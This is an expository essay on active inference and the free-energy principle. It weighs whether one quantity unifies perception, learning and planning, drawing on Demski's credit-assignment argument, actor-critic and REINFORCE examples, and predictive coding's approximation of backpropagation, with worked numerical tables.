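# Active inference and the free-energy principle as one account of learning and action, and whether it removes the split between learning and planning

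## Perception, learning, planning and the claim that one quantity covers them

Active inference is a theory of how living things perceive, learn and behave. The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed it from his more general free-energy principle, which holds that any system that keeps its form over time behaves as if it minimised a quantity called variational free energy. In a brain, this quantity measures roughly how badly the brain's model of the world fits its sensory input. An animal can improve the fit by changing its beliefs or by changing the world, and on Friston's account perception, learning, movement and planning are all ways of doing one or the other. *Active Inference* (Parr, Pezzulo and Friston, 2022), the first full textbook on the theory, builds it on a "single imperative to minimize free energy".

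Philosophers have usually separated epistemic reasoning, which concerns what is true, from instrumental reasoning, which concerns what to do. If proponents of active inference are right, this division disappears. Critics think the division is real, because an agent can find out that a prediction was wrong by observing what happens, but can't observe what an untried action would have led to.

An everyday example involves all four tasks. A woman sees from her kitchen window that the lawn is wet. When she works out whether it rained in the night, she is inferring the present state of the world, which the theory calls perception. Over many mornings she can also learn how often it rains where she lives, and how often dew or a sprinkler wets the grass instead. This learning changes her general model rather than her opinion about last night. Opening the door requires movement, which she controls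 by adjusting her muscle commands as her arm travels. Deciding whether to mow today or tomorrow is planning, because she has to compare courses of action whose results she has not seen.

### Variational free energy

Suppose that before looking out she gives rain a probability of 0.3, which is her prior. She also believes the grass will be wet with probability 0.9 if it rained and 0.2 if it did not. These are the likelihoods of wet grass. The prior and likelihoods together make up a generative model, a joint probability distribution p(o,s) over hidden states s (rain or no rain) and the observations o that they cause (wet or dry grass).

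Her model gives wet grass a total probability of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. By Bayes' rule, the posterior, which is the probability of rain once she has seen the lawn, is 0.27 / 0.41, or about 0.66. The surprise of an observation is the negative logarithm of its probability under the model, −ln p(o). Here it is −ln 0.41, or 0.89 nats (the nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). Surprise in this sense depends on the model rather than on what she feels, and the same lawn would have a lower surprise under the model of somebody who lived beside a leaking hydrant.

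With two hidden states the sum for p(o) has two terms. For a street scene it would have a term for every arrangement of objects, surfaces and light that could have produced the image, and neither a brain nor a computer can go through them all. Variational inference, a technique that statisticians borrowed from physics, gets round the sum. The reasoner picks an approximate belief q(s) and scores it by its variational free energy:

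F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o,s)] = KL[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

E_q is the average over hidden states, weighted by the belief q. The first expression uses only what the reasoner has, her belief and her model. Writing p(o,s) as p(s|o) p(o) turns it into the second. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average under q of ln q(s) − ln p(s|o). It measures how far one distribution is from another, and it is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. Free energy is therefore never less than surprise, as *Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System* explains, and equals it exactly when the belief is the true posterior.

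If the woman looks at the wet lawn and keeps her prior as her belief, her free energy is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.27) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.14), about 1.16 nats. Her free energy under other beliefs is as follows.

| Belief that it rained | Free energy F (nats) | Divergence from the posterior (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 (the prior) | 1.16 | 0.27 |
| 0.66 (the posterior) | 0.89 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.16 |
| 1.00 | 1.31 | 0.42 |

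Being certain that it rained gives a higher F than ignoring the lawn. Only the posterior brings F down to the surprise of 0.89, so finding the lowest F gives the same answer as Bayes' rule. Gershman (2019) concludes in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* that when q may be any distribution, minimising free energy is Bayesian inference under another description. The two can differ when a modeller restricts q to make the search feasible, for instance by treating the hidden causes as independent of one another or the belief as a bell curve. The best q still allowed then usually doesn't match the posterior.

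Changing the belief is only one way to lower F. Suppose the lawn turns out to be wet on seven mornings in ten. A model that expects wet grass with probability 0.41 then has an average surprise of about 0.78 nats, and raising the prior for rain to 0.71 brings the average down to 0.61. That is learning. (Raising the probability of wet grass without rain to about 0.6 would do just as well, so these data alone cannot tell her which part of the model was wrong.)

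Action lowers F by changing the observation. If the woman dried the lawn, she would see dry grass, whose surprise under her original model is only 0.53. Her surprise would fall, but she would have learned nothing about the night. Acting to minimise surprise makes sense only if the model predicts the observations the agent wants, and active inference builds those preferences into the model.

Planning is harder to fit under the same quantity, because F depends on an observation and the agent has not yet observed tomorrow's lawn. Active inference therefore scores plans by another quantity, expected free energy, which averages over the observations each plan is likely to produce. Despite the shared name, this may not be the same quantity as the one in the table above.

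### From Helmholtz to active inference

The idea that perception is inference is much older than this mathematics. In the 1860s the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz argued that seeing depends on unconscious inference, in which the visual system draws conclusions about what caused the light at the eye. He argued that the viewer can neither observe this process nor stop it. For example, people still see the sun go down even though they know that the earth turns.

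Free energy came to the subject through artificial neural networks, where *Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System* traces its use to work by Geoffrey Hinton and Douglas Hofstadter. In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published a layered model of the visual cortex in which each level predicts the activity of the level below and receives back only the error. After they trained it on photographs of natural scenes, its error units responded to a short bar but fell quiet when the bar grew longer, a property that had puzzled physiologists in real cells. Short edges in natural scenes usually belong to longer ones, so the higher level predicts a long bar well and little error remains. *A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning* (Bogacz, 2017) presents Friston's account of perception as an extension of this model, with learning by Hebbian rules, which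 change the strength of a connection according to the joint activity of the two neurons it joins.

According to *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026), a 2003 proof formally linked predictive coding to approximate Bayesian inference by showing that such inference on a free energy yields predictive coding's error terms. In *A theory of cortical responses* (2005), Friston set out to restate Helmholtz's ideas in the terms of modern statistics. He proposed that the cortex's response to a stimulus minimises the free energy induced by that stimulus, while changes in the synapses minimise free energy averaged over all the stimuli the brain has met. This covered perception and learning, and by 2010 Friston had added action and was offering the principle as a candidate for a unified theory of the brain. Two philosophers, Jakob Hohwy in *The Predictive Mind* and Andy Clark in *Surfing Uncertainty*,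 brought these ideas to a much larger readership, and the textbook by Parr and colleagues includes planning. The evidence for the earlier claims about perception and learning is mostly about the sensory cortex, and it does not automatically support the later claims about action and planning.

Four terms are easy to confuse. Predictive coding is an algorithm in which predictions pass down a hierarchy, errors pass up, and the estimates at each level change until the errors are small. Predictive processing is a family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts its input and uses the errors to correct itself. The free-energy principle is a claim about everything that persists, with or without a brain, and active inference is the theory of behaviour that Friston and his collaborators built on this principle.

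Each of these four can be right or wrong independently of the others. Gershman stresses that predictive coding does not follow from the free-energy principle alone. Friston and his colleagues also had to assume that the generative model is hierarchical, that the approximate belief splits into independent bell curves, that a quadratic function can stand in for the free energy near its minimum, and that the brain descends the gradient of that function. The doctoral thesis *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) notes that theories of brain processes derived from the principle do not strictly need its full mathematics to be valid. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who writes about the algorithms of the brain, accepts much of predictive processing but rejects the principle outright. In *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023), he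 agrees that the human cortex runs a generative model and updates it on prediction errors, but he thinks the principle adds nothing to that.

### The charge of tautology

In its general form, the principle concerns any self-organising system that is statistically separable from its surroundings and maintains itself at a steady state away from equilibrium. Statistical separation means that the system has a boundary, and that anyone who knew the boundary's state would learn nothing more about the inside by examining the outside. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (Millidge, 2021) summarises the claim as being that such a system "can be construed as" minimising variational free energy, and so as inferring the hidden state of its environment. The principle also links persistence to avoiding surprise, where "surprising" means improbable for that system. A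 fish spends nearly its whole life in water, so water is a probable condition for it and dry land an improbable one. A fish that kept visiting improbable conditions would not survive long.

Byrnes objects that the free-energy principle is an unfalsifiable tautology. Whatever follows from it also follows from its premises, which in his reading amount to little more than that a system regulates itself and holds together, so people need to think about the principle only if it makes thinking easier. Noether's theorem, which ties every symmetry in the laws of physics to a conserved quantity, is a tautology in the same sense but is very useful to physicists, while other tautologies are mathematical trivia that can be ignored. Byrnes puts the free-energy principle with the trivia, because he has yet to meet a claim about the brain's algorithms that is easier to discuss with its help. He also doubts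 that a principle that applies to bacteria as well as people is a good place to start on human curiosity or self-reflection.

Its defenders concede most of this. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) write in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* that the principle is "so simple that it is (almost) tautological". They compare it to the principle of least action in mechanics, which doesn't teach anyone to throw a ball but gives a physicist what is needed to simulate a particular ball's flight. A footnote credits Millidge with a better analogy, again Noether's theorem, so the two sides disagree only about whether the tautology is useful. Friston and colleagues argue that a modeller who simulates a particular creature has to specify a generative model for it, and so commits to a specific and falsifiable theory. They also allow that the principle may be testable to the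 extent that its postulates refer to a particular class of empirical phenomena.

I find no reason in Gershman's analysis to refuse them this defence.

He accepts the principle as sound mathematics and questions only its standing as a theory, since it makes different claims under different assumptions. When a model built on it fails, the cause may be the idea that the brain is Bayesian, the algorithm, or the particular generative model, and a test is of little use unless it can distinguish between these.

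However, if the principle holds of every persisting thing, as this defence says, it also holds of an animal whose brain perceives by one mechanism and plans by another. The principle is therefore not evidence that the two mechanisms are one. The claim that active inference joins learning and planning has to rest on the process models, which are specific accounts of what a brain or a machine computes when it perceives, learns, moves or plans.

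There is little experimental evidence for those models so far. *Prediction in action* lists predictions that distinguish active inference from rival theories, such as that goal-directed action relies on optimistically biased prior beliefs. It finds the support for them "fragmentary" because few experimenters designed their studies to distinguish the theories. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* treats active inference as falsifiable but reports that some researchers doubt whether its predictions differ enough from those of other theories. The models' structure is easier to examine than their fit to the brain because their equations are public.

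### Three tests of unity

It is easy to write one equation that covers several tasks. Given any two tasks, each with its own measure of error, one can add the measures together and say that both tasks reduce the sum. A claim that the tasks are unified therefore needs to be tested on more than its notation. Byrnes grants that a single equation can cover both changing one's predictions to match the world and changing the world to match one's predictions, but he denies that a single algorithm does both.

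- **Quantity.** Do the tasks minimise the same function, with each term meaning the same thing throughout, or does the name "free energy" cover several functions?
- **Procedure.** Does the same method find the minimum in each case, using the same kind of feedback?
- **Guarantee.** Does reaching the minimum, or approaching it, assure the same kind of success?

Even in simple statistics, two methods can minimise the same quantity but use different procedures and offer different guarantees. Fitting a straight line to data and training a neural network on them may both involve minimising squared error. A formula gives the best-fitting line in one step, provided the data determine a unique one. Training the network requires following a gradient step by step and may stop at a poor solution.

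The example of the woman at the window already partly answers the third test. Minimising free energy guarantees her only the best belief about rain that her model allows. If the neighbour's sprinkler runs every night and she has never considered sprinklers, she will reach the minimum and still be wrong about the rain. A plan has to meet a further standard, because she also needs the mowing to go well.

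## Why learning to act is harder than learning to predict

By tomorrow evening the woman with the lawn will know whether her forecast was right, but not whether she picked the better day to mow, because she will have mowed on only one of them. In *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019), Abram Demski, who writes on decision theory and machine learning, uses this difference to argue that a learner can't work out how to act better from feedback on its actions alone. It has to get that direction from something that has learned to predict. He calls the essay "slightly crazy" and offers its central steps as conjecture.

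Demski uses "credit assignment" to mean the problem of turning feedback into improvements to a strategy. The strategy has interacting parts, such as the rules in a program or the people in a company, and the feedback may be a single number, such as last quarter's profit. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, usually use the term more narrowly. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the challenge of associating actions with their long-term consequences.

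### A forecaster and a driver

Demski assumes that learning requires a gradient, meaning a direction of change that is more likely than not to improve the learner. He uses the term loosely, so it includes a Bayesian's shift of probability from one hypothesis to another.

Anyone learning to predict, he claims, gets such a direction from every observation. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.3 and it rains. Her surprise is −ln 0.3, or 1.20 nats. She can also calculate that it would have been 0.51 nats if she had forecast 0.6, and 0.11 nats if she had forecast 0.9. She can score every forecast she could have made from that one observation, and on that day's evidence she should have given rain a higher probability.

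Suppose a driver can reach work by a hill road or a valley road. She takes the hill road and arrives after 25 minutes. She chose badly if the valley road would have taken 20 minutes, and well if it would have taken 35. She can't tell which from this trip, so she doesn't know whether to take the hill road more or less often from now on.

The driver knows which choice led to the 25 minutes, but many learners don't know which of their actions led to a result. In Demski's example, the critical action comes at step 12 and its reward at step 32, with nineteen other actions in between that might have produced it. A forecaster never has this problem, because she always knows which forecast was wrong.

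Demski concludes from these premises that a learner must improve its actions indirectly. It first learns to predict how well things will go, which it can do because experience corrects its predictions, and then uses those predictions to adjust its behaviour. He calls this difference between learning to predict and learning to act the gradient gap.

Feedback on forecasts is noisy too. If the chance of rain is 0.3, then 0.3 is the best forecast, yet each wet day makes a higher forecast look better and each dry day makes a lower one look better. Over many days these effects cancel out. The forecaster still has an advantage over the driver, because she can use each day's weather to score every forecast she could have made, while the driver can score only the road she took.

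The driver could try the valley road tomorrow, but the traffic may be different that day. She could instead compare both roads for the same morning in a traffic simulator, but that requires a good model of the roads. Demski criticizes much "model-free" learning, in which a program learns what to do without predicting what will happen, on the same grounds. Its designers often let the program practise in a simulated world as many times as it needs, which he regards as cheating.

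### The actor and the critic

Actor-critic learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, fills the gap with two learned components. The actor is the policy, here a rule that gives each road a probability. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come from any situation.

Let the driver's reward be the time she spends on the road, in minutes, with a minus sign. The hill road takes 25 minutes on average and the valley road 35, and at present she takes each of them half the time. A well-trained critic will therefore put the journey from her front door at 30 minutes. This morning she takes the hill road and reaches a bridge after 12 minutes, and from the bridge the critic's estimate is another 14. The change in her prospects is

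δ = r + V(bridge) − V(home) = −12 − 14 + 30 = +4

where r is the reward collected on the way to the bridge and V is the critic's estimate of the reward still to come. Things are going four minutes better than the critic's estimate at the door, so the learning rule raises the probability of the hill road. It can do so before she reaches work and without any report from the valley road. With the true expected value in hand, Demski points out, credit assignment would be solved, since an action after which expected value rises was a good one in expectation.

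The same δ also corrects the critic, whose estimate for the front door moves from 30 minutes towards 26. The critic has a target to learn from, as the forecaster does, but the actor doesn't, because δ only makes the road she took more or less likely in future, without identifying the right one. The actor's update also depends on how good the critic's estimates are. If workmen closed a lane beyond the bridge last night, the estimate of 14 minutes is out of date, and the driver's habit will shift towards a road that has become slow.

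Textbooks call actor-critic learning model-free because a system that uses it to learn to drive, for example, doesn't predict the traffic or the view from the car. Demski argues that the critic still learns to predict, though only expected value.

### Learning from reward alone

Policy-gradient methods give us reason to doubt the claim that a learner needs something else to tell it which way to change its behavior. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, has no critic. After each journey, it changes the probability of the road taken in proportion to the reward.

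Let the driver take the hill road with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), where θ is a single number that sets her preference. Raising θ makes the hill road more likely, and at θ = 0 she takes each road half the time. REINFORCE changes θ by the reward times the derivative, with respect to θ, of the log-probability of the road she took. At θ = 0 this derivative is +0.5 for the hill road and −0.5 for the valley road.

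| Road taken | Minutes | Change in θ from reward alone | Change in θ after subtracting the critic's estimate of 30 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hill | 25 | −12.5 | +2.5 |
| Valley | 35 | +17.5 | +2.5 |
| Average | 30 | +2.5 | +2.5 |

The changes are given before scaling by a small step size. Without a critic, a journey on the hill road, the better one, pushes her away from it. A journey on the worse road pushes her away from that road harder, so on average she moves towards the hill road. The average change, 2.5, is exactly the slope of her expected reward. Demski remarks that a learner can follow a gradient this way without being able to calculate it, even when some of its steps go in the wrong direction.

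This makes the changes noisy, because each one is 15 above or below the average. If she held θ at zero and averaged the changes, she would need 36 journeys before the typical error in her average fell to 2.5, the size of the slope she was trying to estimate. If she subtracts the critic's 30 minutes, every change is in the right direction, whichever road she takes.

Noise gets worse when one reward has to train many parts. In *Structural Credit Assignment in Neural Networks using Reinforcement Learning*, Gupta, Mihucz and colleagues describe an early strategy for training neural networks that treated each node as an agent with its own reinforcement learning method. *Learning to Solve the Credit Assignment Problem* reports that this type of learning converges more slowly as the number of neurons grows. Neural networks are usually trained with backpropagation, which traces an error back through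 the network to each connection. The paper proposes that each neuron use a reinforcement-style strategy to learn an approximation of the gradient that backpropagation would give it. This hybrid could match gradient-based learning on two common kinds of network. It is close to what Demski describes, because the neurons learn to estimate the gradient before they follow it.

As far as Demski can tell, policy-gradient methods also rely on ergodicity, the assumption that the environment keeps returning to the same situations, so that averages over time converge. This is roughly true of a commute but not of a choice of career. He grants that the universe may eventually prove ergodic, but only after a wait longer than the time until its heat death. In practice, most of these methods also divide experience into episodes, such as single games of chess, and match each episode's rewards with the actions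 in that episode. An animal can't divide its life into unrelated episodes like that.

In the discussion below the essay, a reader proposed a version of REINFORCE without episodes, in which every reward reinforces all earlier actions, but older ones less. Demski at first took the fading weight for a crude, fixed model of which actions matter. He later decided that undeserved punishments and rewards should cancel in the long run, and that the fading can express how little the learner cares about distant rewards. On that reading, he wrote, REINFORCE does close the gradient gap. He called it a plausible counterexample, though he still wondered whether it needs something like ergodicity.

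This concession weakens the essay's argument. A learner can improve its actions without a separate predictor if its situations recur and it can make a great many trials. It needs the predictor when it has few trials or meets a situation only once, and people usually speak of planning in those cases.

### Evolution as a counterexample

Natural selection improves behaviour without predicting anything. Genomes that leave more descendants become more common, and nobody has to estimate how a different genome would have fared, because many genomes are competing at once. Demski accepts evolution as a counterexample to his view. As in prediction, the gradient doesn't have to be estimated separately, since it is each genome's actual reproductive success.

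Demski doubts that engineers can copy this process. Someone who evolves computer programs has to choose which ones to copy and which to delete, much as a cattle breeder does, and needs an outside standard for choosing. Given a standard, the engineer can run each program for a whole trial and compare the totals. Demski calls this offline learning and agrees that it has a gradient. The driver is learning online, so she has to improve during the one series of mornings she has.

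Animals can't use evolution's gradient either, because selection works through their deaths. If learning to act takes two levels, an evolved animal needs both to learn anything within its lifetime. A lifetime is also an imperfect trial, because a count of offspring at death would miss the benefit of helping existing descendants. A parent or grandparent who spends effort on them may have fewer descendants but leave them better able to reproduce.

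### What is wrong with two levels

Splitting the learner into a predictor and an actor works, and decision theory already holds that an agent needs probabilities to maximise utility. Demski is still dissatisfied with the split. Some of his reasons are matters of taste, such as that it seems odd to run two separate learning procedures, but others are stronger.

An agent's practical needs should influence what it learns. The driver has limited time and attention, and a precise forecast for a road she will never take is useless to her. But it is risky to let success in action shape the predictor. The critic is meant to estimate journey times accurately. If the learning rule instead favoured estimates that made her choices look good, the easiest improvement would be to predict a short journey from every bridge, and every road would then seem to deserve credit. The part of the agent that pursues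 reward must therefore be able to consult the predictor but not alter it.

Demski illustrates the danger with the classifier systems that the computer scientist John Holland began to develop in the 1970s. These were programs made of many small rules. A rule that produced a good output received money and passed some of it back to the rules that had activated it, which did the same in turn. This scheme, called the bucket brigade, supported useful chains of rules but also parasites, which accumulated money by activating useful rules while contributing nothing themselves.

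Demski also objects that a two-level agent has two aims. It chooses actions to maximise utility and beliefs to maximise accuracy, so it amounts to "two different consequentialist agents". Readers disputed this in the comments. One compared beliefs to a pocket calculator, which is useful to its owner without sharing the owner's goals. Another said that a predictor just follows a rule that happens to increase accuracy, and doesn't search for ways to increase it. Demski agreed that he had overdramatised. He restated his objection as a worry that an agent free to tamper with the machinery correcting its predictions could score them as accurate even when they weren't. The calculator comparison answers the objection about two aims, but not the worry about tampering.

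Demski thinks there is also a theoretical problem, because the mathematics of learning has good results for predictors and poor ones for agents. AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable model of its environment, combines a learning predictor with a fixed decision rule. Little can be said for its policy except that it is the best one by AIXI's own beliefs, which is trivial because AIXI chooses its actions that way. He contrasts this with the complete class theorem of classical decision theory, which starts with an agent that has no probabilities and derives them from its willingness to accept any change that helps in some circumstances and hurts in none. The theorem therefore justifies beliefs by their usefulness, whereas in machine learning the predictor has to work before anyone can judge what is useful.

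### Byrnes on the two algorithms

Byrnes uses much the same reasoning to deny that the brain revises its predictions and changes the world with a single algorithm. He argues that changing predictions to match the world is a supervised learning problem, in which the learner can compare each answer with the correct one. When a prediction fails, the senses provide the correct answer immediately and in detail. Changing the world to match predictions is a reinforcement learning problem, because whatever a person does, there is no correct answer about what they should have done instead. He concludes that a theory that treats the two as one problem takes readers further from understanding how the brain works.

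Byrnes notes that the critic in an actor-critic system gets an error signal, so it can also learn by supervised learning. Only the actor needs another method, which presumably includes a way to balance trying new actions against repeating ones that have worked. But he thinks the brain's critic is separate from its model of the world, with the critic centred on the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain, and the world model on the cortex.

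Demski sees the gap between learning to act and learning to predict as a defect and would like a more unified way of learning, whereas Byrnes sees it as a fact about brains that a good theory should make clear. The case for separate algorithms is strong for a learner that adjusts its actions directly from reward. It is weaker for an agent that has already learned how the roads behave, because such an agent can calculate how long each road will take and choose accordingly. It doesn't need to be told how long the other road would have taken if its model can estimate this well. Active inference is a proposal of this kind. Its proponents also claim that the brain uses the same calculation to perceive.

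### Demski's reply on predictive processing

A reader of Demski's essay raised this proposal as an objection. The claim that action lacks a gradient seemed implausible to the reader, who had been reading Clark's *Surfing Uncertainty*. On the reader's account of the book, the brain uses the same machinery to predict the senses and to control movement, and its commands to the muscles are its predictions of what the body is about to feel. In a passage the reader quoted, Clark writes that the generative model does the work other theories assign to special motor controllers. He counts this as an advantage only if the right beliefs emerge naturally in the course of perception. The reader was unsure how the model learns, but thought the theory seemed to need one update process where Demski had two.

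Demski agreed that this was relevant. He wrote that Friston and others in the field were at least trying to cross the gradient gap with a unified theory. He wasn't sure what to make of the attempt, but he had the impression that predictive processing obscured the issue more than it resolved it.

Demski observed that predictive processing treats choosing actions, like forming beliefs, as a problem of prediction. The driver learns what the roads are like, adds an expectation that she will arrive on time, and infers which road she must be about to take, rather than learning a habit from good and bad journeys. Most of Demski's essay concerns the opposite strategy, in which one reward-driven process would have to produce both beliefs and actions. He accepted that many of his arguments therefore don't bear directly on predictive processing, which has no reward-driven part that could corrupt the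 beliefs. Its proponents still have to explain where the expectation of arriving on time comes from, and why the driver doesn't simply revise it when she is late. Demski suspected that Friston might be relying on evolution to supply the expectation, which would suit animals better than machines, but he called this an oversimplification because Friston also presents designs for artificial agents.

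Demski also suspected that predictive processing is "more or less" the Bayesian solution. If so, it would need a grain of truth to get good results: the agent's prior must give some probability to the process that actually generates its observations. He had left Bayesian models largely out of his essay because he didn't want to assume a grain of truth.

He also suspected, though he said he might be completely wrong, that the two levels come back as learning and inference. Planning may be only inference, but inferring which road to take gives a good answer only if the model of the roads is good, and the inference doesn't improve the model. Learning improves it, using journeys the driver has already made. Learning would then be the protected layer, and planning would depend on it much as the actor depends on the critic.

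## Perception and learning as reducing prediction error

One way to check Demski's suspicion that learning and inference are two separate levels is to look at the equations of predictive coding. Bogacz works through them using the example of a simple animal that must judge the size of a piece of food with one light-sensitive receptor. Larger items reflect more light, and an item of size v gives an average intensity of v². The receptor's noisy reading u varies around that average with variance Σ_u. Earlier meals have led the animal to expect a size near v_p, with variance Σ_p.

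Bogacz assumes that the animal keeps only its single best estimate of the size, φ, and not a whole distribution. Apart from a constant, the free energy of that estimate is

F = ½ [(φ − v_p)²/Σ_p + (u − φ²)²/Σ_u + ln Σ_p + ln Σ_u]

The first term contains the difference between the estimate and the expected size. The second contains the difference between the light that arrived and the light that an item of size φ would reflect. These differences are the prediction errors. F squares each one and multiplies it by its precision, the inverse of its variance, so an error counts for less where the signal is noisier. (Bogacz writes the function with the opposite sign and climbs it.)

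### Settling on an estimate

Suppose the reading is 2, the expected size is 3 and both variances are 1. An item of size 3 would reflect light of intensity 9, so the expectation fits the reading badly. The animal improves its estimate by moving φ down the slope of F, in proportion to

−∂F/∂φ = (v_p − φ)/Σ_p + 2φ(u − φ²)/Σ_u

The first part moves the estimate towards the expected size, and the second moves it towards a size that would explain the light. The factor 2φ is the rate at which the predicted light changes with the estimate. At a starting estimate of 3, the first part is zero and the second is 6 × (−7), or −42. Bogacz's exercise uses time steps of 0.01, so the first step lowers the estimate by 0.42.

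| Estimate φ | Light it predicts | Estimate minus expected size | Reading minus predicted light | F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.00 (start) | 9.00 | 0 | −7.00 | 24.50 |
| 2.58 (after one step) | 6.66 | −0.42 | −4.66 | 10.93 |
| 2.34 (after two steps) | 5.49 | −0.66 | −3.49 | 6.32 |
| 1.57 (settled) | 2.46 | −1.43 | −0.46 | 1.13 |

The estimate settles at about 1.57, where the upward pull from the expectation and the downward pull from the light both have a strength of 1.43. Neither error is zero. The estimate is well below the usual size but slightly above the 1.41 that the light alone would give. It is also the peak of the exact posterior distribution, which Bogacz computes for comparison. In this example F has only one minimum, but in a larger model the descent can stop at a poor local minimum.

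Precision determines how much the prior and the sensory reading each influence the estimate. If the receptor were much noisier, with Σ_u at 10, the same reading would give an estimate of about 2.06. Bogacz suggests that attention could work this way, by reducing the variance of the features the animal attends to.

### Revising the expectation

The animal can also learn from the meal. With the estimate held at 1.57, the slope of the same F with respect to the expected size is

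−∂F/∂v_p = (φ − v_p)/Σ_p = −1.43

At a learning rate of 0.05, the expected size falls from 3 to 2.93, and F falls from 1.13 to 1.03. Learning also adjusts the variances by following the slopes of F. The estimated size differed from the expected size by more than one standard deviation, so Σ_p rises to 1.03. The light differed from its predicted value by less than one standard deviation, so Σ_u falls to 0.98. At the next meal, the animal will rely slightly less on its expectations and slightly more on its receptor.

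The updates for perception and learning therefore descend the same function, using the same two errors. Here, perception and learning pass the test of quantity and most of the test of procedure.

For each item, the animal should move its estimate all the way to the minimum of F, but it should move v_p, the expected size, only a little. If it held the variances fixed and minimised F completely over both for this one item, both would end at 1.41, both errors would vanish, and the animal would lose everything it knew from earlier meals. A good v_p keeps F low on average over many meals. Bogacz shows that v_p stops drifting once it equals the average of the estimated sizes, though it still changes slightly with each meal because every item is different.

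Adjusting the variances to lower F can mislead the animal. If its estimate equals the expected size, it can reduce F without limit by shrinking Σ_p towards zero, which lowers ln Σ_p and makes the animal certain that all food is the same size. This happens because the animal uses a point estimate, and a belief with some spread would prevent it. Friston did keep the estimated variances from falling below 1, but for a practical reason, according to Bogacz: the network settles very slowly when a variance is close to zero.

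### From one receptor to a hierarchy

A model of the sensory cortex stacks this arrangement in levels. Each level l holds estimates x_l, and the level above computes a prediction of them, μ_l, from its own estimates and a set of connection strengths θ_l. The precision-weighted error is ε_l = (x_l − μ_l)/Σ_l. F is half the sum of (x_l − μ_l)²/Σ_l over all levels, plus the logarithms of the variances. The two updates become

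estimates: −∂F/∂x_l = −ε_l + ε_(l−1) · ∂μ_(l−1)/∂x_l

connections: −∂F/∂θ_l = ε_l · ∂μ_l/∂θ_l

An estimate moves until the error at its own level balances the errors it causes at the level below. When a prediction is a weighted sum of activities, as it usually is, a connection changes by the error at one end times the activity at the other. This Hebbian rule needs no information from the rest of the network.

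In Bogacz's proposed neural circuit, some neurons carry the estimates and others carry the errors, because both have to change as soon as the input does. Expectations and variances have to last for the animal's lifetime, so the circuit stores them in the strengths of its synapses.

### Two speeds or two layers

Usually the activity settles first, and then the connections change. In *Error Highways*, Mohammadi and Ororbia (2026) identify these phases with the two steps of expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical algorithm that alternates between inferring hidden values under a fixed model and refitting the model to those values.

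On Demski's view, the slow phase is the same as the protected layer. If the local food is unusually dark, the animal will underestimate every item, however long its estimate takes to settle, and only a change in the parameters can correct this. The connections also depend on the settled estimates, so a network that changed them too quickly would learn from poor estimates.

The argument on the other side starts from Demski's reason for shielding the predictor, which was that a reward-seeking part of the agent would gain from distorting it. In the food example, no part of the agent gains from a false estimate, because both updates improve the fit between the model and the light. Nothing shields the parameters either. They change in response to errors that the inference produces, so a bad inference directly affects the model.

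Inference and learning don't have to be separate phases. According to *Predictive Coding Implemented as a Hardware Substrate Computes Gradients faster than Backpropagation* (2026), a newer variant called incremental predictive coding does both in each update, and the network still learns useful behaviour. The cortical model in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* also learns continuously.

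The second reading fits the equations better. The slow parameters work as a long memory, and they change slowly because they have to average over many observations. But this conclusion doesn't extend to a model that contains wishes, such as the driver's expectation of arriving on time, as well as evidence and beliefs learned from it.

### How local updates approximate backpropagation

A synapse in the brain has no access to most of the activities and connection strengths that backpropagation uses, so many neuroscientists consider the algorithm biologically implausible. Whittington and Bogacz (2017) found in *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network* that the local updates above can closely approximate backpropagation.

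A predictive coding network can learn from examples with known answers, as a child does who sees a letter and hears a parent pronounce it. During training, the input is fixed at one end of the network and the correct output at the other, and the activity in the levels between them settles. Suppose a chain has a single hidden unit, an input of 1, two connections of strength 1 and a correct output of 2. Without the output fixed, the network would output 1, which is 1 too low. Backpropagation leaves the hidden activity at 1 and assigns a change of 1 to each connection. In predictive coding, the hidden activity first moves to a compromise between the 1 predicted from the input and the 2 that would produce the correct output.

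| Method | Hidden activity | Change in first connection | Change in second connection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backpropagation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Predictive coding, output variance 1 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Predictive coding, output variance 100 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The last row uses a learning rate 100 times as high to make up for the smaller errors. When the output variance is large, the correct answer has little effect on the hidden unit, so its activity stays near the value that backpropagation uses. Whittington and Bogacz show that this holds in general. The two methods also agree closely when the network's predictions are nearly right, because fixing the output at the correct answer then barely changes the hidden activity. Whittington and Bogacz also trained networks with two hidden layers of 600 units on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Backpropagation and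 both versions of predictive coding ended with no errors on the training images and error rates of 1.7 to 1.8 per cent on the validation images.

*Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop along Arbitrary Computation Graphs* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) extended the result from layered networks to any differentiable program. Its convolutional networks matched backpropagation on three colour-image datasets harder than MNIST, and its recurrent networks matched it on text. The convolutional networks needed roughly 100 times as much computation as backpropagation, because their activity took 100 to 200 steps to settle for each update.

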